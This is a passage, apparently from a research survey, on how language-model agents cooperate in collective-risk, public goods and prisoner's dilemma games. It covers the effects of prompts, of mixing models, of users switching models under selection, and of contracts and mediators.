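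The leaderless groups had no altruistic or group-minded members, so comparisons with them partly reflect members' personalities. Elected leaders did not outperform a good permanent leader. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be honest scored 220.6 under a permanent leader who cared about the group and averaged 178.6 under elected leaders. Elections helped avoid bad leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

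A manager's powers matter too. In the hierarchical game, managers can't take tokens from the others for themselves. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power over a shared pool of money that grows back each round unless the agents take too much. That agent moves last, either as a "boss" who can take no more than anyone else or as a "king" who can take everything that is left.

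Among the six models in the paper's main results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of games without a leader, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. Each model played only five games per condition, and results varied widely between models. GPT-4o preserved the pool in every game. GPT-5 preserved it in every game without a leader or with a boss, but in none with a king.

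## Five deployed models share a collective risk

In a collective-risk game, agents can lose their own savings by giving too little, whereas in Borah's game they ruined a shared pool by taking too much. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game for groups of people, and the participants in Brussels later delegated a version of it to simple agents. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play 3,950 games of it. Several of these researchers had also run the English and Vietnamese games described earlier.

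### The game and its equilibria

As in Brussels, six players each give 0, 2 or 4 units a round for ten rounds. Here they start with 40 units each, the target for the shared pool is 120, and everyone sees after each round what each player gave. If the group reaches the target, the players keep the units they have left. If it doesn't, a single lottery determines whether they all lose those units, which happens with probability p. Players never get their contributions back, so anything above 120 is wasted.

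The best plan for the group depends on p. If the group will miss the target, any contributions are wasted, so players should give nothing and can each expect to keep 40(1 − p) units. If the group will reach the target, players should give exactly 120 units in total, or 20 each, and each keeps 20 for certain. Reaching the target is therefore better when 20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 0.5. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 36 units at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9.

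A selfish player faces the same comparison if the other five each give their fair share of 20. Giving 20 meets the target and leaves the player with 20 for certain, while giving nothing leaves the player with 40 with probability 1 − p. So a selfish player also contributes when p is above 0.5. But in the five-player public goods game, a selfish player keeps everything whatever the others do.

If the others give nothing, one player can add at most 40 units, which can't save the group. So as long as p is below 1, nobody giving anything is an equilibrium. In the only other equilibria, the pool comes to exactly 120 and no player gives more than 40p, because a player who gives more would do better to give nothing and take the risk. At p = 0.9, this limit is 36 units, so a player could rationally make up for much of what others fail to give. Below p = 0.5, the limit is less than 20 and six such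 contributions can't add up to 120, so giving nothing is the only equilibrium.

A contribution costs the player money and helps nobody when p is zero, when the pool has already reached 120, or when it can no longer get there. Neither fear of losing everything nor concern for the group explains giving in these situations, so they help show whether a model responds to the stakes.

### Copies of one model at eleven levels of risk

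The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. None is its developer's most capable model. Huynh and colleagues chose them as the kind a firm might use to run many agents at once. The Qwen and Grok versions answer without reasoning at length first. Huynh and colleagues ran ten games, all in English, for each combination of conditions. Because they tested only one model per developer, the results can't show whether a difference comes from the developer or the particular model.

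The standard prompt described the pool as a "climate account" that the group must fill to the target. It included twice the figure this required, 2 units per player per round, but didn't give the agent a goal. Each prompt listed all earlier contributions but not their total.

Six copies of a model played together at each risk level p from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The table shows how much each agent gave on average over ten rounds. The last column compares the agents' expected payoffs with the best that a group could have achieved, averaged over all risk levels.

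| Model | Given at p = 0 | Given at p = 0.1 | Given at p = 0.9 | Groups that reached 120 (of 110) | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 108 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 110 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 77 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 110 | 80% |

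All the models except Grok gave about the same at every positive level of risk, although the best plan changes from giving 0 to giving 20 at p = 0.5. Four of the five gave as much when there was no risk. Luna gave nothing at p = 0 and its full share at p = 0.1, so its giving depended on whether there was a risk, but not on how large the risk was. Grok gave more at high risk in this test, but most of that difference disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the games with the same prompt.

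People respond to the risk much more strongly than the models do. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, half of the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. The models' contributions bought nothing, but the people had an additional reason to give. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

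The success rates are a poor measure of how well the agents did. Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Gemini agents kept 20 units each and Grok agents only 5. Grok's groups had usually reached the 120-unit target by about the seventh round, and each agent then gave another 13 units on average. Gemini's fixed contribution of 2 units per round is the best possible plan when p is at least 0.5, but at p = 0.1 it leaves each agent with 20 units when 36 were possible.

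Qwen failed for a different reason. Its agents gave 2 units in 99% of their decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95% of them gave nothing in the last round. All its groups would have succeeded if the agents had repeated their ninth-round contributions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012) points out that a narrow miss is the worst result for a group, because the members contribute nearly the full amount and still face the lottery. Most of the human groups also missed the target narrowly.

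Luna's failures look more like a mistake about what the others would do. Suppose the pool holds 110 units before the last round, so the group needs five more contributions of 2. Each of the six agents can see that the other five could supply them, but if two agents skip the round, the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. Across all games with the standard prompt, Luna skipped the last round 53% of the time when the others' fair shares would have been enough, and 2% of the time when its own was needed. As a result, groups of Luna agents that were ahead of schedule before the last round reached the target in only 27% of 26 games, while groups exactly on schedule reached it in 92% of 99 games.

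#### Could the models just be cautious?

An agent that badly wants to avoid losing everything might give 20 units even when the risk is small. Economists often describe such caution with a utility function in which money w is worth w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. At γ = 0, a player cares only about the average payoff. With this function, a player prefers 20 units for certain to a 1 − p chance of 40 if

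γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.1, a player gives its share only if γ is at least 0.85. Once γ reaches 1, ending with nothing is infinitely bad, and the player gives its share at any positive risk. Contributions that stay flat from p = 0.1 to p = 1 are therefore consistent with a sensible, strongly risk-averse agent. Luna's choices are consistent with such an agent at every level of risk. The other four models' contributions at p = 0 are not, because any player who prefers more money to less would choose a certain 40 units over a certain 20.

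### Changing the words and stating a selfish goal

The prompt's two hints at an equal split might have produced the flat contributions. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the hints, no model gave significantly less. Grok gave all 40 units, and Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.8. Qwen's groups then reached the target in all 30 games, but their expected earnings fell from 10.8 to 5.2 units per agent. The hints seem to have helped these two models find the right amount to give.

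The team also replaced words such as "climate account", "must" and "disaster" with neutral ones, but most of the giving at p = 0 remained. They then added an opening to the neutral version, describing the game as a paid experiment and telling the agent to care only about its own final earnings.

| Model | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
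|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving when there was no risk (p = 0), so their earlier contributions were not due to an inability to see that giving was pointless. Only Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its fair share at high risk. Grok hardly reacted to the goal.

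The selfish goal did little harm to these groups and sometimes helped them. At p = 0.1, all of Luna's groups with the selfish goal missed the target, but each agent gave only 7.7 units and had a 90% chance of keeping the other 32.3. Its expected payoff was therefore about 29 units, compared with 19.7 under the standard prompt. At p = 0.9, nine of Luna's ten groups succeeded with the selfish goal and seven without it. A deployer can't assume that a more cooperative instruction is better for the group when the shared target may not be worth the contributions it requires.

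Huynh and colleagues tested a single sentence, on groups of copies of the same model. They didn't try a goal such as maximising the group's payoff, so it is unclear whether the models responded to selfishness in particular or to having any explicit goal.

#### Correct answers that don't affect play

The team repeated the games at three levels of risk and interrupted one agent in each group to ask whether its average payoff would be higher if it gave 2 units every round and the group reached the target, or if it gave nothing and the group missed it. The answers had no effect on the game.

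Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At p = 0.1, these three models answered that giving nothing paid more 97% of the time in the first and fifth rounds. The agents that gave this answer still contributed 20.1 units on average, almost the same as the 20.3 they gave at p = 0.9. Qwen answered that giving nothing paid more at every level of risk, including p = 0.9, where this is wrong.

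A very cautious agent could give the correct answer and still contribute, because the question was about averages. The team also didn't ask the question at p = 0, where caution gives no reason to contribute. Even so, asking a model questions about a game is a poor way for a deployer to find out how it will play.

### One model among scripted partners

Next, Huynh and colleagues put one agent in a group with five scripted players, without telling it that they were scripted. The scripted players always gave 0 in some games, always 2 in others, and always 4 in others. Under a fourth script, they gave 2 first and then the allowed amount closest to the average of the other players, so in practice they always gave 2.

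If the partners always give 0, the group can't reach the target, and if they always give 4, it reaches the target without the agent. In both cases, the agent's best response is to give nothing. If the partners always give 2, the best response is to give nothing when p is below 0.5 and to give 20 when p is above 0.5.

Across the 1,000 games, every model always contributed something. In the 186 games where an agent played optimally, it gave exactly 20 units. The models therefore played optimally only when their usual contribution happened to be the right one.

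An agent can't know its partners' rules at the start, so giving something in the early rounds may be reasonable. The outcome was usually certain after round six, when an agent could give at most 16 more units. The table shows how much each model gave before and after that point.

| Model | Partners always give 4: before | After | Partners always give 0: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
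| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost completely stopped giving once their contributions could no longer matter, while Qwen and Grok continued. Some of that continued giving could be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the total in the pool. This explanation is less convincing when the partners have given nothing for six rounds, because the agent then only has to add up its own contributions.

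Claude, Gemini and Luna gave the most when their partners gave their fair share, and less when their partners gave nothing or the maximum. This resembles the hump-shaped pattern that Fischbacher and colleagues found in a few students. Here the rules explain it, because a contribution is useful only if the group needs it and can still succeed. Qwen compensated for partners who gave less, as many of the agents programmed in Brussels did, giving 29.9 units in total when its partners gave nothing and 18.1 when they gave 2 each round. But it kept compensating after the target was out of reach.

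For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the agent gave when playing with partners whose contributions were fixed. The level of risk, including any effect it had on responses to partners, accounted for at most 5%, compared with 50% for an agent that always chose the best response. Grok's total depended mostly on its own first move. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and then tended to repeat its opening move.

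### Two models in one group

Qwen's habit of skipping the last round does more damage in a group that aims for exactly 120. Suppose five players give 2 units every round and Qwen does the same through round nine, bringing the pool to 108 units. In the last round, the other five give 2 units each and Qwen gives nothing, so the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. If Qwen had also given 2 units, all six players would have kept their remaining 20 for certain.

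| Risk p | Each of the five expects | Qwen expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 |

At p = 0.9, skipping the round saves Qwen 2 units but lowers its expected payoff by 17.8. Skipping would raise its expected payoff only if the risk were below one in eleven, since 22(1 − p) has to exceed 20. Unlike a last-round defection in the prisoner's dilemma, this move hurts the agent that makes it. Qwen skipped the round 93% of the time whether or not the group needed its contribution, so it seems to have been responding to the round number.

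Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of models at three levels of risk, in groups with one to five agents of one model and the rest of the other. When the pool stood at exactly 108 before the last round, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1%. The table shows the effect of adding one Qwen agent in place of a member of a group of agents that all ran the same model. The last two columns give the expected payoff of each remaining original member at p = 0.9.

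| Model | Six copies: reached 120 | Five copies and one Qwen: reached 120 | Payoff without Qwen | Payoff with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Gemini's exact success rate with Qwen is quite uncertain after thirty games (the 95% interval is 20% to 53%), but the drop from 100% is far too large to be chance. Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 contained Qwen. If Qwen had given 2 units wherever it gave nothing in the last round, with all other contributions unchanged, 298 of those 323 groups would have succeeded.

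Gemini contributes exactly its share, which is the best choice when all its partners are reliable but a poor one when even one is not. Claude gives slightly more than its share. In groups of copies at p = 0.9, this leaves each agent with about one unit less, but with one Qwen in the group, each Claude agent ends up with about nine units more than a Gemini agent does. Developers who don't know which agents their model will meet therefore have good reason to build in a small surplus, although testing only groups of copies would make it look wasteful.

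Slack also benefits the partner that made it necessary. At p = 0.9, the lone Qwen among five Claude agents could expect 20.8 units, about two more than each of them. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and the same lottery, so if the group reaches the target, two members' payoffs differ only by the gap between their contributions. If the group misses it, the expected difference is (1 − p) times that gap. So for any p below 1, a member who gives less than the others can expect to earn more than they do, even if the low contribution made the group fail.

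This hurt Grok's agents most. In a group with five Grok agents, a lone Claude agent gave 16.1 units, a lone Gemini agent 14.6 and a lone Luna agent only 10.5. Claude and Gemini mainly stopped once the pool had reached 120, while Luna gave less from early in the game. At p = 0.9, the lone Luna agent had an expected payoff of 30.6 units, compared with 5.8 for each Grok agent. Luna's reliance on others can also cancel out a generous partner's help. Groups of five Luna agents and one Grok agent reached the target in 77% of games, about as often as groups of six Luna agents.

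### Which model selection favours

If users copy whoever earned the most, the models in use will change over time. Huynh and colleagues simulated this selection using the payoffs from their games. Each agent's five partners are drawn at random from the population, and its payoff is the average over all the groups it could end up in. One agent then compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how many units more the other earns. If the other earns 2 units more, the chance of switching is 88%. Occasionally a single agent with a new model arrives, and its model either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one arrives.

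The table shows which model the population uses most often in the long run and how often groups reach the target, both for a population of one group and for a population of 30 agents.

| Risk p | Six agents: leading model (share of time) | Target reached | Thirty agents: leading model (share of time) | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen (89%) | 9% | Qwen (100%) | 0% |
| 0.5 | Qwen (66%) | 28% | Gemini (100%) | 100% |
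| 0.9 | Qwen (47%) | 47% | Gemini (100%) | 100% |

If the population used each model equally often, groups would reach the target about 75% of the time. In a population of six, selection therefore makes groups fail more often than choosing models at random would.

The example with the pool of 118 shows why population size matters. At p = 0.9, Qwen expects 2.2 units and each of the other five expects 2. If these six are the whole population, Qwen has the highest payoff, and the others tend to copy it. Qwen's loss of 17.8 units doesn't make them less likely to do so, because each of them lost 18.

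Now suppose there are 30 agents, one Qwen and 29 that always give their fair share. Only five of the 29 can be in Qwen's group at a time, and the other 24 are in groups that succeed. A fair-share agent therefore expects (5 × 2 + 24 × 20)/29, or about 16.9 units, while Qwen still expects 2.2, so agents tend to copy the fair-share model. Even a population of seven, one more than the group size, can be enough to give fair-share agents the advantage, since each then expects (5 × 2 + 1 × 20)/6 = 5 units. In the simulation, which uses the less extreme payoffs from the real games, Gemini became the leading model with seven agents at p = 0.9 and with eight at p = 0.5.

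Cooperation can recover by the same logic after Qwen has taken over a large population. At p = 0.9, a single Claude agent among five Qwen agents earns less than they do (4.7 units against 5.9). But because it sometimes gets its group to the target, it earns more than Qwen agents in other groups, which earn only about 2.2. A newly arrived Claude agent has an 87% chance of taking over a population of 30 Qwen agents, compared with 7% for Gemini, whose exact contributions can't make up for Qwen's missing ones. Claude's generosity opens the way for cooperation, but Gemini can then replace Claude by giving slightly less, and the population hardly ever ends up using Claude.

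At p = 0.1, Qwen wins in both populations because groups that miss the target lose little on average. Its groups have an expected payoff of 19.5 units per agent, far below the 36 they would get by giving nothing. Selection cannot lead to that higher payoff because all five models give something at low risk with the standard prompt.

A larger population is different from a larger group. According to Huynh and colleagues, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar game with strategies written by language models and found that copying successful players led larger groups to selfish behaviour and low payoffs. Groups in the five-model simulation always have six members, and the extra agents in a larger population provide results to compare with each group's.

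How deployers judge agents affects which one they choose. A deployer who ranks the members of each group by earnings would pick Qwen over Gemini, while one who compares average earnings across many groups would pick Gemini at p = 0.5 or 0.9. The second method works only if some groups don't include the agent that causes the failures.

When Huynh and colleagues resampled their games, the leading models stayed the same in at least 93% of the repetitions. But if agents respond only weakly to payoff differences, no model clearly dominates the population of six. The result also depends on which models are available. Luna leads the population of six if Qwen is removed, and the larger population at p = 0.5 and 0.9 if Gemini is removed. Better strategies may exist outside this set, since *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* found that players who hold back early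 and make up for it later outcompete players who give a constant fair share.

All the payoffs in the simulation come from the standard prompt, but Qwen's habit of giving nothing in the last round, which lowers payoffs, depends on the prompt's wording. Across the prompts that Huynh and colleagues tried, the share of Qwen agents that did this ranged from 41% to 100%. A deployer could therefore change which of the models selection favours by rewriting the prompt alone.

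## Contracts, mediators and what survives when users switch agents

Changing the rules of the game, rather than the agents or their prompts, can let even a selfish agent earn more by cooperating. *CoopEval* compared four ways of doing this with agents whose prompts told them to maximise their own points. The agents rarely cooperated under the original rules but usually did with a mediator or binding contracts. *CoopEval* also simulated what happens when users move to whichever model earns more.

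### Four mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Repetition gives players a reason to keep cooperating. By the formula from the beginning, mutual cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. A player who ends cooperation gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if players can expect at least one more round. In the study, the chance was 0.8, which means four more rounds on average. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but even three rounds of retaliation would make a defector lose an expected 1.95 points, more than the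 1 point gained.

With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees what that partner did recently. Defecting can hurt a player later because new partners may respond to it. But a player who defects to punish a defector has the same record as one who exploits a cooperator. In one version, players therefore also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, so that they could tell the two apart.

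A mediator is a third party, here a program, to which players can delegate their move. Everyone knows its rule in advance. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the other player defects, both choices earn 1. Delegating is never worse than defecting, so a player can delegate without having to trust the other.

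A contract adds payments between the players. Suppose anyone who cooperates receives 1.5 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

| Points for a player who | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defects | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more in either case. Any payment above 1 point has the same effect, and no money has to come from outside the game.

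The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for the proposals it approved of, and the agents then played the game under the winning proposal. They could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

The researchers prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, though repeated games require a high enough chance of further rounds. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism works best with real agents.

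### How much the mechanisms helped

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played three times in every possible combination, including with copies of themselves.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The 0.8 chance of another round was enough to make cooperation possible in all of them.

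The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved when all six were equally common. Everyone defecting counts as 0% and everyone cooperating as 100%. The figures for individual games are the published average payoffs, converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
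| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, all the agents except GPT-4o nearly always defected. These included Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning, which the researchers don't count as reasoning models. Li and Shirado, by contrast, had found that models without reasoning were often highly cooperative. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. A simpler explanation is the prompt, because an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round should defect.

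Repetition worked much better in the two-player prisoner's dilemma than in the three-player public goods game. In the public goods game, withholding contributions to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, and GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. A group of three drawn at random from the six agents includes at least one of these models seven times in eight.

Reputation helped least, and the longer record made results worse, though in theory it should help. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Under the reputation mechanisms, agents also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the incentives suggest. The researchers think the models may handle long histories badly, which could explain why the longer record didn't help.

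Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one choice was better and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". A contract makes the decision easier, since the best action is usually obvious once the payments are in place. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so not every agent has to be good at writing contracts.

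The average gain under contracts doesn't show how the agents divided it. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen 1.78. The margins of error are wide, but on these figures Claude's users would have been better off without a contract. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to agents that defect. A deployer should check what its own agent earns under the contracts it accepts, as well as what the group earns.

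#### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 defects here but not in Affonso's games

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected without a mechanism, although it cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games. The number of rounds explains part of the difference. In the repeated version of *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, with the same instruction to maximise its own points, Claude earned 1.81 points a round. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat player would average only 1.4, so Claude almost certainly cooperated in most rounds.

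The instruction probably matters too. Affonso's prompt set no goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32% of the time in round ten, when a selfish agent would defect. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in at least 96% of Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemmas, so a single round is not enough to make every Claude model defect. In the collective-risk game, stating a selfish goal led Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop giving when there was no risk.

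Nobody seems to have tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the instruction changed. The two studies also differ in Claude's partners and the payoffs, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

### When users move to better-earning models

To simulate users switching models, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. Every model starts with the same share of users. At each step, the share of a model changes according to

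new share = old share × e^(0.1 × payoff) ÷ total,

where the total is the sum of the numerators for all models, so that the shares still add up to one. The payoff is what a model earns on average against the current population. As users switch, each model's partners change and so does its payoff. The researchers repeated this step 1,000 times.

Suppose half the users in a one-round prisoner's dilemma have an agent that always cooperates and the other half have one that always defects. Defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators regardless of how many users have each agent, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 10% at each step. After 50 steps, fewer than 1% of users still have a cooperative agent.

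The study found the same pattern without a mechanism, where the gain achieved fell from 7% to 2% as users left GPT-4o, the only agent that had cooperated often. With repetition, the gain rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators or contracts to about 100%. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation, because agents changed partners every round and had no separate payoff for each combination of models.

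Cooperation increased in these simulations only because users moved to models that already cooperated well with each other, not because any agent learned to cooperate. In the repeated public goods game, for example, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 1.5 points against the final population, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen earned 1.24 to 1.31. A model could also lose an early advantage. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen had the second-highest payoff in the starting population and the second-lowest in the final one.

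#### The starting shares

The researchers started every simulation with equal shares, which could greatly affect the results for repetition. Suppose some users have a tit-for-tat agent, the rest have one that always defects, and the chance of another round is always 0.8. The table shows the average payoff per round, with later rounds weighted by their chance of taking place.

| Agent | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
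|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.8 |
| Always defects | 1.4 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat earns more than defection only if at least a quarter of users already have it. If 90% of users start with a defecting agent, the rest abandon tit-for-tat, even though everyone would be better off if all agents played it.

A good mediator avoids this problem. An agent that delegates to it gets 2 points against another delegating agent and 1 against a defector, while a defector gets 1 against either. Delegating agents can therefore spread from any starting share. So can agents that accept a good contract, if they defect when the other player refuses it. Mediators and contracts may therefore be most useful when few agents cooperate at first, which *CoopEval* did not test.

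### Copying prompts and written strategies

A user can also keep the same model and copy another user's instructions. The result then depends on what users copy and how they measure success.

In an early study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources to benefit another. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the top half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents.

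Selection may not have caused these changes. If Claude tends to make a strategy slightly more generous each time it rewrites one, generosity will rise over the generations even if the survivors are no more successful than the others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* addresses this problem in its own experiment with a neutral condition without selection.

Huynh and colleagues report that in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

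In the five-player public goods game, a free-rider earns more than the contributors in its group, so anyone who copies the group's top earner copies the free-rider. But a free-rider lowers the group's total earnings, so selecting whole groups by their totals favours contributing. A firm that runs many teams of agents could select this way by copying the prompts of the most productive team rather than those of the highest-scoring agent. Users who choose agents independently have no obvious reason to do this, because each cares about their own agent's earnings.

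#### Larger groups of written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated selection among them. Zúñiga Bolívar later applied this approach to newer models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* extended it to larger groups and let simulated users choose the model and its attitude.

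For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The simulation had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. Their agents played four games of 20 rounds, seeing only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

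Each user then compared their agent's total payoff with that of a randomly chosen user's agent, and sometimes switched to that user's model and attitude. The chance of switching was 50% if the payoffs were equal and could range from 27% to 73%. Users who switched got a new strategy that the other user's model had written with the same attitude, not a copy of the other agent's code, so selection could favour a type of agent but not an especially good individual strategy.

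The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total payoff possible to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

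Selfish agents dominated all three games in groups of 64. In the public goods game, 65% of users ended up with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agent. Groups made up only of these agents had nearly the lowest welfare possible, while groups of selfish Gemini agents still did fairly well. Users therefore moved towards the agents that did the most damage when everyone used them.

The researchers suggest that small groups do better because they are more likely to contain only collective agents, and such groups earn more. But the simulation forms groups at random, so collective and selfish agents have equally cooperative partners on average at the start of a game. A collective agent can therefore earn more only if its behaviour makes the others cooperate more. This can happen in a small group. Gemini's collective strategies for the public goods game typically cooperated only if all three other players had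 just cooperated, so one defector could end cooperation for everyone.

In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also weakened as groups grew. The multiplier was always 2, so each unit contributed returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore gains by contributing if it leads to more than one additional contribution from the others in a group of four, or more than 31 in a group of 64. Using a multiplier of 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at 0.5 and show how much of the decline comes from group size itself.

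The simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, both of which could make users slower to switch agents. Varying the strength of selection changed the numbers, but larger groups remained more likely to end badly. The agents had no mediator, contract or way to identify a free-rider, so the results don't contradict those of *CoopEval*.

In smaller interactions, cooperation can last even when prompts compete. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* had 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, but its stability depended heavily on both. GPT-4o had become less cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, so the model alone doesn't determine whether cooperation lasts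 under selection.

### Contracts and mediators between competitors

Contracts in *CoopEval* are enforced automatically. The game records every action correctly, and no agent can refuse to pay afterwards. Competing deployers would have to arrange this themselves, for example by having a marketplace hold a deposit from each of them.

In the five-player public goods game, a free-rider gains 13.6 tokens by keeping everything, so a deposit slightly above that would deter free-riding if the marketplace caught every free-rider. If it caught only half of them, the deposit would have to exceed 27.2 tokens, which is more than the 20 tokens each player starts with. Contracts are therefore most realistic where contributions are easy to verify, such as payments or deliveries, and harder to use where nobody can tell how much effort an agent made. The firms behind the agents also have to accept that an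 agent's promise binds them.

Using a mediator takes less money than using a contract, but more trust. Suppose two competitors can delegate to a mediator, and one suspects that the mediator might favour its rival by making it cooperate while the rival defects. Delegating would earn the suspicious player 2 points if the mediator is honest and 0 if it isn't, while defecting would earn 1, so the player should delegate only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one half. If it also expects that the rival might not delegate, it has to trust the mediator more. A mediator run by one of the competing developers would probably struggle to earn this trust unless the others could check that it follows its published rule.

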